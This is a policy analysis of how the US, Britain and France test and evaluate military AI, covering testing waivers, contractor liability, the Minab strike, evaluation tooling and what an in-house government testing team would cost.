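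The under secretary who set up the board also supervises the Pentagon's AI office and, under Directive 3000.09, oversees standards for developmental testing of autonomous weapons. One person is responsible for delivering AI quickly, for part of the checking, and for the board that can waive checks. The independent test office is outside that chain of command, so its loss of specialists is more serious.

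The strategy also requires the AI office to arrange for new models to reach users within 30 days of public release. Hegseth made this a primary criterion for buying models. If a full round of testing takes three weeks, only nine days remain for security checks, installation and training. The strategy calls for measuring deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but not specifically for measuring how often systems make mistakes.

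Hegseth gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" terms, which were at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic, in its contracts for AI services. The terms prevent a supplier from forbidding a lawful use, but they don't ensure that the model is good at it. For example, officers could lawfully ask a language model to summarise intelligence before a strike even if it got one summary in twenty wrong. Without the supplier's restrictions, the department depends more on its own tests to find the jobs a model should not do.

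*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, predicts that these terms will be in tension with companies' usual safety limits and that the board will shorten the time available for testing.

### What the board can waive

The board's power depends on where a testing duty comes from. The table uses the 2023 version of the directive.

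| Testing duty | Source | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test of a major program before full production | Statute | Congress, which let some software programs skip it in December 2025 |
| Live-fire test of a major weapon or vehicle | Statute | The Secretary of Defense, by certifying to Congress that the full test would be unreasonably expensive and impractical |
| Assessment of widely used AI systems | 2026 defense act | Congress |
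| Senior review of a new autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09 | The Deputy Secretary of Defense, for urgent military need |
| Realistic testing of weapons with autonomous functions | Directive 3000.09 | Possibly the Barrier Removal Board |
| Withheld test set for an AI model | The Pentagon's 2024 AI testing manual | The department, including the board |

The directive's waiver covers only the senior review. A weapon exempted from that review must still go through realistic developmental and operational testing, whichever purchasing route the program uses. But this testing requirement is not in statute, so the board could claim the power to waive it.

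AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces a law that requires the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It is unclear whether this requirement covers waivers from the board, because the board's authority would come from the January strategy, not the directive. Hegseth's memo does not require the board to publish its decisions, so outsiders may never learn that it has waived a test.

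The department can also change the directive itself. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A revision could matter more than a waiver because it would change the rules for every weapon. An earlier law requires the department to brief Congress within 30 days of any change.

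The president's memorandum also limits how far the department can go in waiving testing. It calls for "rigorous" measures to assure AI systems, including testing, and a Pentagon board can't overrule the president. But agencies still have wide discretion over how much testing is enough. The memorandum also requires them to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. That could help testers a great deal, because the government could hold back an update until they have checked it.

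Writing the directive's testing duties into law would protect them from the board. Congress was considering provisions on autonomous weapons for the 2027 defense act, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported progress in the Senate.

### Is speed worth the risk?

Hegseth's argument for moving fast on AI is similar to his argument for buying weapons faster. In both cases, he argued that waiting can be more dangerous than accepting some faults. He called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He also wanted to learn from its use in the field and get feedback from operators within days.

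Whether he is right depends heavily on how quickly users notice a bad model. Suppose a unit looks for 100 vehicles a week with software that finds 80, and most updates raise that to 90. During three weeks of testing, the unit would miss 30 vehicles that a good update would have found. But if it installs an untested update that finds only 60 and takes five weeks to notice, it misses 100 vehicles that the old version would have found. On these figures, the unit finds more vehicles on average by skipping the test if fewer than about 23% of updates are bad (30 ÷ 130). If it takes 25 weeks to notice a bad update, the threshold falls to about 6% (30 ÷ 530).

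This assumes that testing would catch every bad update, and it counts only missed vehicles. One mistake that kills civilians could outweigh many weeks of better performance. The case for speed is therefore much stronger for a program that drafts routine letters, whose mistakes staff can see, than for one that helps choose targets.

*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a comment from George Washington University's law school, criticises the strategy for presenting oversight and speed as a direct trade-off. It argues that testing used to be the baseline but officials can now negotiate it away. The "any lawful use" terms move responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government, while retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the staff who buy and oversee these systems. The comment also objects to making "model objectivity" a main purchasing criterion without giving contracting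 officers a way to judge it.

The point about staff is the most persuasive, because officials who waive a test need to understand it to judge whether it is worth running. The vacancies in the AI office and the cuts to the independent test office make that harder. The charge that the strategy abandons evidence for speed goes too far, though, because Hegseth also ordered more simulation and continuous field experiments. These can reveal faults that a formal test would miss, as long as someone records the failures and has the authority to withdraw the software.

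### The assessment team Congress ordered

Congress took a slower approach. Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act requires a team led by the head of the Pentagon's AI office to write a common framework for assessing AI models, according to *The NDAA*, a legal commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026). The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, security, documentation, and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use and create a process for approving uses.

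Little of this was due by December 2026. The department had to create the team by 1 June 2026, but it is unclear whether it met that deadline. The framework is due in June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems are due by January 2028, two years after the act passed. The team must brief Congress within 30 days of each main milestone, which gives lawmakers a chance to press for faster work.

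Congress set no minimum standard of performance. Basumallik and colleagues thought this was partly sensible because a standard in law could quickly go out of date, but they criticised terms such as "governance structures" as vague. They also pointed out that the act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department. Under that definition, a targeting program with 40 expert users might not need an assessment but a chatbot that helps 2,000 clerks would, even though the targeting program's mistakes could be far worse. A threshold based on possible harm would make more sense.

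The act also created a steering committee to prepare the department for much more advanced AI. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, but as of the end of June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee had met.

### Following a mistake through the chain

Suppose a testing firm reports that 95% of the objects the drone software labels as military trucks really are military trucks. The firm has not noticed that none of its test footage shows snow. That winter a unit uses the software in snowy mountains, and an aircraft destroys a civilian bus that the software had labelled as a military truck. Several people could have prevented the strike.

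The developer knew what was in the training footage and could have warned that it contained no snow. The integrator, the company that combined the model with video feeds, maps and screens, may have hidden the software's low confidence in its label. The evaluator should have reported which conditions the test covered. The program manager could have ordered a winter test or told the unit not to use the software in snow. The commander approved the strike and could have asked for another source to confirm the target.

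The military puts most of the responsibility on the commander. The directive requires senior commanders to use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in ways consistent with how the weapons were tested and certified. They can do so only if someone tells them what the tests covered. The law of war generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If the evaluator's report gave the commander no warning about snow, that mistake could excuse the commander without making the evaluator answer for the deaths.

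A requirement for human involvement does not close this gap. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person approves each shot. Forty-two countries called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Even under that stricter standard, a bad test report can mislead a person who approves each target.

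June's presidential memorandum also does not specify who answers for a faulty test. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable at every level, but that passage concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy.

### What only the government may decide

Federal purchasing rules bar agencies from hiring contractors for "inherently governmental" functions. These are jobs so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must do them, such as commanding troops or setting policy. A contractor may test drone software and recommend fielding it, but a government official must make the decision.

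The rule is harder to apply when the official can't judge the recommendation. *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions*, a 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office, allows a contractor to develop options if officials can override them. Under the letter, the arrangement is improper if the contractor's role is so extensive, or its work so close to the final product, that officials effectively no longer make the decision. If an official signs every clearance a testing firm recommends and lacks the skill to question any of them, the arrangement could be close to improper.

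In the bus case, the rule would make the official, not the firm, responsible for fielding the software, but it would not make anyone pay for the mistake. Depending on the contract, the government could withhold payment, require the firm to repeat the work or record its poor performance. The firm could also face penalties under the False Claims Act if it knowingly or recklessly submitted false results to get paid, but not for an honest mistake.

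### Could anyone sue the evaluator?

The most important case on the liability of military suppliers is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing in part that the escape hatch opened outward and so could not be opened against the water pressure. A jury awarded $725,000, but an appeals court threw out the award. The Supreme Court, in a 5-4 decision, created a defense for military contractors and sent the case back to the lower court to apply it.

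A contractor can avoid liability under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment matched those specifications.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that choosing a military design involves trade-offs between safety and combat performance that the government should make. If juries could hold contractors liable for those choices, contractors would pass the cost on to the government. The Court added the duty to warn because the defense would otherwise give contractors a reason to keep quiet about dangers they knew about.

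AI developers may find the first condition difficult to meet, because nobody specifies the values of a model's millions or billions of parameters the way the government can specify the shape of a hatch. A company that sells the Pentagon a model it built for the public will struggle to show that officials approved a precise design. A supplier that trained a detector to detailed military requirements would have a better argument, although those requirements might cover only the detector's accuracy, not how it works.

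The defense fits evaluators even less neatly, because they sell judgments rather than equipment. But in *Hudgens v. Bell Helicopters/Textron* (2003), a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to a company that maintained Army helicopters. A testing firm could argue that the government approved a detailed test plan, and that the firm followed the plan and disclosed every danger it knew about. This argument might succeed if the government's plan left out snow. It is much weaker if the firm chose the footage itself, because the government did not make the decision that caused the harm.

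The duty to warn gives evaluators a good reason to write down what a test left out. But it covers only dangers the company knows about, which gives the company an incentive not to look for faults it would then have to disclose. The government has to correct this incentive through its contracts, for example by requiring tests under particular conditions and full records of failures.

People harmed in war face further legal barriers. US service members generally can't sue their own government for injuries connected with their service, which is one reason Boyle's father sued the manufacturer. After a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, a federal appeals court rejected claims against companies that helped build the Navy's Aegis air defence system (*Koohi v. United States*, 1992). Judges have since disagreed about how far to protect contractors from lawsuits over combat.

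### The strike on the school in Minab

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, by then a targeting system run by Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A US strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

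A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, which suggests that the military needed a reliable way to notice when information about a target was out of date. The military may have spent longer than that on the school, because many teams work at once and planners may prepare targets months ahead.

Who is responsible depends on which of the reported causes led to the strike. If the intelligence was old, the people who maintained the target records may be at fault, and the software may have correctly processed wrong information. If someone ignored a warning, responsibility depends on who received it and who had the authority to stop the strike. If staff relied too much on AI, the fault could lie in their training, in how the screen presented the information, or in operational tests that never examined how people used the system under pressure. All three could have contributed, but the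 public evidence does not establish that any of them caused the strike.

Palantir denies that there is evidence against its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The denial may be correct, but Palantir has an obvious interest in making it, and outsiders can't check it without the records.

Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the strike, but The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that in June Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. He said that a human makes the final decision. Anthropic is the company best able to investigate Claude, but it may not have the information to do so if the model contributed to an error. It also can't show that Claude had no part in the strike, if that is the case.

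The directive's senior review might not have applied to Maven even without a waiver. The directive covers only weapons, and a program that recommends targets for people to approve does not fire anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the software linking the steps of an attack should itself be treated as a weapon system. Stricter rules would then apply to it, but a review would help only if it tested the whole process, including how old the intelligence is and how the staff behave.

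To find out what happened in Minab, investigators would need the target's file with the date of each image, the software version in use, and a log of what the software displayed. They would also need any warnings, the names of the people who approved the strike, and the test reports those people relied on. The Pentagon could release a summary without revealing secret methods. Its annual test reports are no longer public, so without a summary, the public has little way to know whether anyone had tested the system for this kind of mistake.

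## How have Britain and France organised their military testing expertise?

Britain and France also hold commanders and officials responsible for the AI systems they use, and those people need reliable evidence of how well the systems work. The two countries chose different employers for the experts who provide it. In 2001 Britain moved most of its defence scientists and testers into a company. France kept technical and test staff in the state agency that buys its weapons, and in 2024 it began hiring AI specialists for a new agency in its defence ministry.

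### What Britain kept in government

The Defence Evaluation and Research Agency did research for Britain's Ministry of Defence, advised it on what to buy and ran its test ranges. The ministry's research budget fell by more than 40% in real terms between 1992 and 1998, and the agency struggled to maintain its skills. Its managers suggested several remedies, including private investment. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-Fourth Report*, published in 2008, they did not highlight that they could benefit personally from this investment, and the ministry accepted their recommendation without an independent check.

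The National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) gives the fullest account of what followed. The ministry first wanted to privatise almost the whole agency, but American defence officials, who shared research with the agency, worried about the sale of sensitive parts, such as those that worked with foreign laboratories. The ministry therefore kept the most sensitive work and about a quarter of the staff in a new government body, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The rest became QinetiQ, which the ministry part-sold to the investment firm Carlyle in 2003 and floated on the stock market in 2006. By then the ten most senior managers held shares worth £107 million, for which they had paid about £540,000.

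QinetiQ took over the test ranges, although the auditors considered them critical to Britain's ability to buy equipment. The ranges needed expensive modernisation, and the ministry awarded the work without competition.

The split also affected what companies were willing to share. Manufacturers had given the old agency designs and data freely, sometimes without keeping thorough records, because they saw it as part of the ministry. After the split, QinetiQ could compete with them. The ministry sorted through about 148,000 records to decide which ones QinetiQ could keep, but its descriptions were often too vague for companies to check the decisions. An AI developer might likewise hesitate to show its training records to a government tester that could later become a competitor.

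### What the range contract pays for

QinetiQ runs the ranges under the Long Term Partnering Agreement, a 25-year contract signed in 2003 and worth up to £5.6 billion. The agreement covers 16 main sites in England, Scotland and Wales, which the ministry still owns, according to QinetiQ's *About the LTPA*.

The ministry pays the fixed costs of keeping the ranges open, and teams pay only the direct costs of their trials. Before the contract, teams also paid a share of the fixed costs. Suppose a range costs £10 million a year to keep open and hosts 20 trials, each with a direct cost of £100,000. Under the old system, a team would pay £600,000 per trial. If half the users left, the price would rise to £1.1 million and drive away more. The auditors found that high charges had deterred users and led to years of underinvestment. American programs that pay for their own tests have a similar reason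 to test less.

In May 2025 the ministry extended the contract to 2033 for £1.54 billion, according to QinetiQ's *LTPA extension worth £1.54 billion to modernise test & evaluation* (2025). That averages £308 million a year, compared with £224 million under the original ceiling. These figures are not adjusted for more than 20 years of inflation, and what the contract covers may have changed, so the increase does not show that testing has become more expensive in real terms.

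The extension also pays for specialist technical expertise, according to *£1.5 billion contract with QinetiQ for test and evaluation services*, a statement from DE&S, the ministry's procurement body. It is unclear how much of that expertise is in AI. To test the drone software, a range can supply airspace, trucks to look for and instruments to record the flight, but someone still has to label the footage and work out why the software missed a truck.

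QinetiQ also uses the contract to offer Droneworks, a service that helps drone companies solve engineering problems and provides specialist assessments (Barton, in *QinetiQ launches ‘Droneworks' and plans complex UAS jamming testing*). Companies would probably find faults earlier this way. But if QinetiQ helped fix a drone and then assessed it for the ministry, it would be judging its own advice.

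### What the auditors found

The auditors' main concern about cost was the lack of competition. The Public Accounts Committee found that no other supplier could do the work. The ministry and QinetiQ renegotiate prices every five years, and from the tenth year QinetiQ could end the contract if it disliked the result. The ministry would still own the ranges, but it would have to find people to run them. The committee and the auditors urged the ministry to develop benchmarks to judge whether QinetiQ's prices were fair.

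The range contract had already proved hard to value. During the sale, Carlyle negotiated £30 million off its valuation of the company because of the contract, whose terms were still unsettled. The auditors thought the reduction was not justified and that the ministry had not fully understood the contract's commercial value, but the ministry and its bank disagreed.

To protect the independence of its advice, QinetiQ had to report every potential conflict of interest. It reported more than 310 in the five years to June 2006. The ministry required firewalls in 43% of cases and saw no conflict in 36%, and QinetiQ withdrew from the commercial work in the other 21%. The auditors thought the system appeared to be working, but noted that the only independent check on the firewalls came from a committee of QinetiQ's own board, which a ministry observer attended. They also expected the system to become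 harder to manage after April 2008, when the ministry would let QinetiQ manufacture defence equipment.

The evidence on lost skill is much weaker. When a defence minister was asked about it in Parliament, he or she replied that the split had aimed to give both organisations balanced and adequate skills (Hansard (2002)). Five years later, the auditors had too little information to tell whether privatisation had helped QinetiQ deal with skill shortages. QinetiQ's resignation rate was consistently below industry benchmarks, which suggests that staff did not keep leaving in large numbers, but doesn't show whether the right experts stayed.

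The auditors said privatisation had made the business more viable and the contract had improved how the ranges were managed. Kirkpatrick, in *Minutes of Evidence*, pointed out that they had examined only how the ministry carried out the sale, not whether Britain should have privatised its testers. Parliament's defence committee had considered that question before the split and concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits.

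### Who tests AI for the British forces?

Britain has no single organisation responsible for evaluating military AI. The Ministry of Defence's main policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, makes each part of the ministry responsible for its own AI. Each part must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the ministry's second most senior civil servant a yearly statement, backed by evidence, that it is using AI ethically.

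The level of approval depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. Critical risks go to that same civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers, while the organisation running the project can approve minor ones. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable limits, officials must withdraw it until they have reviewed it.

Like the Pentagon's AI testing manual, the policy requires independent checks on separate data. It also requires new tests after each update. The requirements are sound, but a cover note describes the policy as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished.

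According to the policy, the ministry had no set description of the skills required for any AI-specific job in November 2024. Where its own staff lack the necessary skills, it must bring in outside organisations to supervise those staff and help them learn. This is a better use of outsiders than just buying a test report, provided that the staff stay long enough to use what they learn. It is unclear how often teams hire commercial assurance firms or which ones they choose.

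The policy is weaker on access to suppliers' models. JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, that contracts consider access to data, algorithms and models. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) warn that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must allow for training and technical assurance.

Dstl contributes research and tools, including an online resource to help project teams discuss AI risks. According to the resource's *Supporting Resources* page, the toolkit in the second part of JSP 936 is not public. Outsiders can therefore read the main rules but not the detailed method for rating a system's risk.

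Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body outside the defence ministry, tests advanced models from leading developers. The rules in JSP 936 on governance, suppliers, verification and assurance give the institute no role, though it seems an obvious source of help with language models. It may help informally or on secret work, but the ministry would still need to test a model on military tasks.

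### France's procurement agency and its new AI agency

France's Direction générale de l'armement (DGA) buys weapons for all the armed forces and has its own engineers and test centres. This arrangement avoids Britain's reliance on one company to run its ranges. But it puts buyers and many of the testers in one organisation, unlike the American system of separate service test agencies.

The French defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, opened on 1 May 2024 and answers directly to the minister. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told a parliamentary hearing that the agency was bringing skills back into the ministry after decades of outsourcing, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025). AMIAD began with about 50 experts from existing teams, had 105 staff by January 2025 and aimed for 300 in 2026.

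Rondepierre said that AMIAD could not match private salaries, but that new pay scales meant salary was no longer an obstacle to hiring. He had an interest in saying so, but AMIAD hired 50 to 60 experts within months, which supports his claim. He expected many of them to leave eventually for large AI companies.

About a tenth of AMIAD's staff were to be service members with operational experience, who would stay for two or three years. AMIAD should lose less technical skill through this rotation than American test units lose through a similar system, because civilians do most of its technical work. The service members bring their knowledge of operations and take some understanding of AI back to their units.

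The agency also needs computers on which it can use secret data. The Ministère des Armées ordered what it called Europe's most powerful classified supercomputer for AI from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French company Orange, and planned to have it fully working by the end of 2025. To run a model there, testers would still need its weights. Rondepierre warned that retraining one large language model for defence would take all of the ministry's existing computing power, and that the new machine would be obsolete within a few years. Testers may have to compete with colleagues who are training models for time on the new machine.

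### Building AI and judging it

The agency's main job is to deliver AI. A presentation for AMIAD's *Journée IA et Défense* (2024) sums up its mission as putting AI into production. But the Ministère des Armées' *Instruction relative à l’organisation et au fonctionnement de l’agence ministérielle* (2024) also makes the agency's director the ministry's technical authority on defence AI. The agency checks the products it delivers, sets the method for its technical evaluations of outside products, and can certify defence AI.

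Under the instruction, the manager responsible for delivering projects on time also runs the quality and certification team. If that team finds a serious fault just before a deadline, the manager has a reason to play it down. The instruction does not require anyone outside AMIAD to check the agency's products, although the DGA or the armed forces may do so.

AMIAD could also be unfair to companies whose products compete with its own. Rondepierre said AMIAD was not competing with industry and had no reason to build a product that a company could supply at the right quality, price and time. That policy is sensible, but AMIAD's own staff may judge whether the company's product is good enough. Fair judgement is becoming more important because the DGA is rewriting its contract terms to make weapons systems accept AI from both start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens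 procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026).

Rondepierre also told the hearing that engineers know exactly what effects their systems have and can explain them. JSP 936 is more realistic, because it accepts that a learned model's individual decisions may be impossible to explain and relies on testing to establish how well the model works overall.

### France's dependence on Mistral

AMIAD still relies on companies for advanced models. In December 2025 the ministry signed a three-year agreement with the French developer Mistral AI, which AMIAD manages, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, reports that the uses of Mistral's technology include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling a unit of robots called Pendragon. These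 uses need very different tests, because a lawyer has time to notice a bad contract clause, while there may be no time to notice a robot's mistake.

Mistral, Thales and Safran are also among the firms behind Arcadia, a command and control project that failed to win European funding because reviewers thought it too French (La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026)).

Rondepierre thought both sides benefited from the relationship with Mistral, because the ministry gained expertise and the company gained unusual problems to work on and a respected customer. AMIAD's own engineers should help it question what Mistral tells it. But AMIAD both manages the agreement and has authority over technical evaluation, so a poor result for Mistral could also embarrass AMIAD. It is unclear whether the agreement gives AMIAD the weights of all the models it uses.

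### How the two systems compare

The table applies the four things an evaluator needs to both countries.

| Need | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Spread across the ministry, Dstl, QinetiQ and other firms | AI specialists in AMIAD, other technical and test staff in the DGA |
| Access | State-owned ranges run by a company; access to AI models depends on contracts | State test centres and a classified supercomputer; access to companies' models depends on agreements |
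| Operational knowledge | Military users, including a joint drone-testing squadron | Military users, and service members posted to AMIAD |
| Authority | Senior officials approve the riskiest uses and can withdraw systems | AMIAD's director is the technical authority, but the DGA runs many of the programs |

France has the clearer plan for building AI expertise inside government, while Britain has published more detailed rules on keeping test data separate and deciding who may accept a risk. To judge which country tests AI better, we would need to know how many people in each can test AI, how often they have stopped or changed a system, and how their results compared with performance in the field. Without this information, a ranking would mostly reflect how much each ministry publishes.

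Differences of scale also limit the lessons for the United States. AMIAD aims to have 300 staff, most of whom would build AI, while the Pentagon's testing workforce has nearly 10,000 people. One agency can serve all the French forces, but the American services each have their own test organisations and would compete for the same specialists. The United States is less likely to have Britain's problem of only one possible supplier, because it has many testing firms and research centers.

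Smaller countries also have more reason to share evaluators. France plans to open an international defence AI centre in Rennes in summer 2027, where several allies would develop and evaluate military AI and work on making their systems compatible, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026). Sharing would spread the cost of scarce specialists, but each country would have to decide how much to tell its allies about its own systems' weaknesses.

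## What would it take for the US government to do more of the evaluation itself?

The Pentagon already employs far more testers than France plans to hire for its AI agency, but it does not know how many of them can test AI. To do more of the evaluation itself, it would need AI specialists, software for running tests, realistic data that vendors have never seen, and contracts that let it examine what it buys. If the government loses these, it can buy replacements for some quickly, but others take years to rebuild.

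### What is hardest to buy back

Test software is the easiest to replace, because many companies sell it and engineers can rewrite it. Only some data can be replaced. The Pentagon can pay people to label the same drone footage again, but it can't get footage of a battle that nobody filmed, or recover a year of analysts' corrections to a chatbot's summaries if nobody saved them.

The government can get access rights for less money before it buys a system than afterwards. While several companies are competing for a contract, the government can make the right to test every update a condition of winning. Once military units depend on the winner's software, only that company can grant the right, and it can set the price.

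Staff take the longest to replace. After the 2025 cuts to the independent test office (DOT&E), its officers regained their data store in about two months but still reported gaps in expertise a year later. In the resources chapter of its annual report for 2025, DOT&E said it planned to study how recent cuts had affected the whole testing workforce, including its expertise in emerging technology. It also listed software integration and data analytics as skills that testers need to measure the performance and risks of AI.

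For a system already in service, access rights are probably the hardest thing to buy back. For the department as a whole, the hardest thing to get is probably people who understand both AI and combat, because no company supplies them already trained. The military can train some itself. The U.S. Army's *AI Challenge propels real-world solutions and workforce skills* describes an internal contest won by five staff from the Aberdeen Test Center, including a mechanical engineer. They used a modern image-analysis model, with the Army Test and Evaluation Command's own data and shared computers. This suggests that some existing testers can learn these methods if they have data and computers to practise on, though a contest is very different from judging a weapon.

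### What a 50-person team would cost

On the ordinary federal pay scale for the Washington area, salaries in 2025 started at about $120,600 for grade GS-13, $142,500 for GS-14 and $167,600 for GS-15, and were capped at $195,200. The example below uses the middle of each grade's range. The rates for benefits, overheads and computing are assumptions, and a real team's costs could differ a lot.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
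|---|---|---|
| 20 staff at GS-13 | $139,000 each | $2.8 million |
| 20 staff at GS-14 | $164,000 each | $3.3 million |
| 10 staff at GS-15 | $181,000 each | $1.8 million |
| Pensions, insurance and payroll taxes | 40% of salaries | $3.1 million |
| Secure offices, travel and training | $100,000 per person | $5.0 million |
| **Staff subtotal** | | **$16.0 million** |
| Computing and labelled test data | $10 million | $10.0 million |
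| **Total** | | **$26.0 million** |

Leaving out computing and data, a government team of 50 would cost about $320,000 per person a year, or $16 million in total. At the Pentagon's 2021 spending per staff year, 50 people would cost $17.5 million at the Institute for Defense Analyses and $19 million at MITRE. Inflation since then would raise those figures by roughly a fifth, to about $21 million and $23 million. The government team's apparent savings depend heavily on overheads. If secure offices, travel and training cost $200,000 per person instead of $100,000, the team would cost about $21 million, the same as at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

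A commercial firm would match the government's cost if it charged about $177 an hour for a staff year of 1,810 hours. Specialists in machine learning may well charge more. But the government pays its own staff all year and a contractor only for the hours it orders. If the Pentagon had only six months of work a year for these specialists, a firm could charge up to $354 an hour before it cost more than government staff.

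Hiring people at these salaries is the harder problem. Much of the pay at AI developers comes in company shares, so it is hard to compare with federal pay. If a developer offered an experienced evaluator $500,000 a year in salary and shares, that would be more than two and a half times the top of the federal scale. Matching that offer for all 50 people would raise the salary bill from about $8 million to $25 million. Paying only the ten most senior people $300,000 each would add about $1.7 million, including benefits, though Congress might have to grant new authority for it.

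The government already has ways around some of its hiring rules. Direct-hire authority lets agencies skip much of the usual process of rating and ranking candidates. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets them borrow staff from universities, research centers and some other nonprofits, normally for up to two years with a possible two-year extension. Section 4092 of Title 10 lets the independent test office appoint up to ten scientists and engineers for limited terms, with more freedom over pay. Ten would make a big difference to an office that the 2025 memo cut to 30 civilian posts. But these authorities only speed up hiring for posts that exist and are funded.

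Some specialists also care less about pay and are attracted by secret data and unusual problems. France's agency hired dozens within months without matching private salaries. But the government would have to keep the people it hires. If a quarter of a 50-person team left each year and each replacement took six months to become useful, the team would lose about six staff years annually, even if it filled every vacancy immediately.

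### What the money could save

The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun is a well-known example of a costly failure. Its embarrassing tests helped persuade Congress to create the independent test office, and the Pentagon cancelled the gun in 1985 after spending about $1.8 billion. That amount would pay for the 50-person team and its computers for 69 years, without adjusting for inflation.

The comparison overstates what the team could save, because evaluators can save only money the government has not yet spent. The government had already spent most of the money for the gun by the time realistic tests exposed its faults. A fairer example would be a $500 million program that testers show to be unworkable when half the money remains. If officials acted on the result and stopped the program, they would save $250 million, or almost ten years of the team's budget.

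Evaluators can also help the government judge what software is worth. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO, 2026), a review of purchases at the Pentagon and three civilian agencies, describes an offer of targeting software for the XM-30, the Army's planned infantry combat vehicle. The licence fees were around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army rejected the offer and began looking for cheaper terms. The whole evaluation team would cost about 5% of those fees. An official who knows how much better one detector is than another can negotiate such a price from a much stronger position.

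### Buying test software: JATIC and Mystic Depot

The Pentagon does not have to build all its testing tools with its own staff. Its AI office runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which develops shared software for testing models. Kitware, one of the contractors, explains in *CDAO JATIC* that the program exists because different military programs had been developing their own tools, with little guarantee that these would work together.

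CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes several tools that the office had finished by February 2024. Terminus, from MORSE Corp, divides data into training, validation and test sets so that each contains a fair mix of subgroups. For the drone footage, that could keep the snow scenes from all ending up in the training set. Gradient writes standard test reports. For units with no computing platform for AI, the office offered RAVEN, a package of open-source tools that runs on anything from a laptop to a supercomputer.

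RealLabel, also from MORSE Corp, uses a model's answers to find probable mistakes in the labels. If the model confidently detects a truck where the human label shows an empty road, RealLabel flags the frame. This saves a lot of checking, but someone still has to look at each flagged frame. If testers accepted the model's answers without looking, the labels would gradually come to match the model's errors, and its score would rise even though the model hadn't improved.

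The AI office (CDAO) has listed JATIC among the testing resources on its website, but it is unclear how many programs use the tools. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office said existing programs would continue. By late November the office's website named only two leaders, and an anonymous source told Vincent that several other senior posts were empty. This matters because a Navy tester who finds a bug in a shared tool needs to know who is responsible for fixing it.

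In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a more ambitious tool, a test harness that could run any vendor's AI system through government tests on unclassified, secret and isolated networks. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* describes the project, called Mystic Depot. The harness would monitor models continuously, run automated attacks on them and simulate a failing communications link. Companies would also develop benchmarks for particular government jobs.

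The request is unusually good on how people and AI work together. It includes a requirement to find out whether such teams do better "than either humans or AI alone", as quoted by Peck in Military Times. Testing only the software would not show this. Suppose analysts find 80 of 100 vehicles by themselves, the software finds 85 by itself, and analysts using the software find 83. The software helps the analysts, but the team still does worse than the software alone, perhaps because analysts are rejecting correct detections.

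The government is supposed to set the criteria so that the supplier doesn't decide what counts as good. But in the request it also asks companies for a method of working out requirements, breaking jobs into tasks and developing scoring rules, which gives them some influence over the criteria. For the drone software, a rule that accepts a loosely drawn box would favour some detectors over others. Officials could approve the rule without noticing this unless someone in government understands it. The project therefore needs some in-house skill before it can build more.

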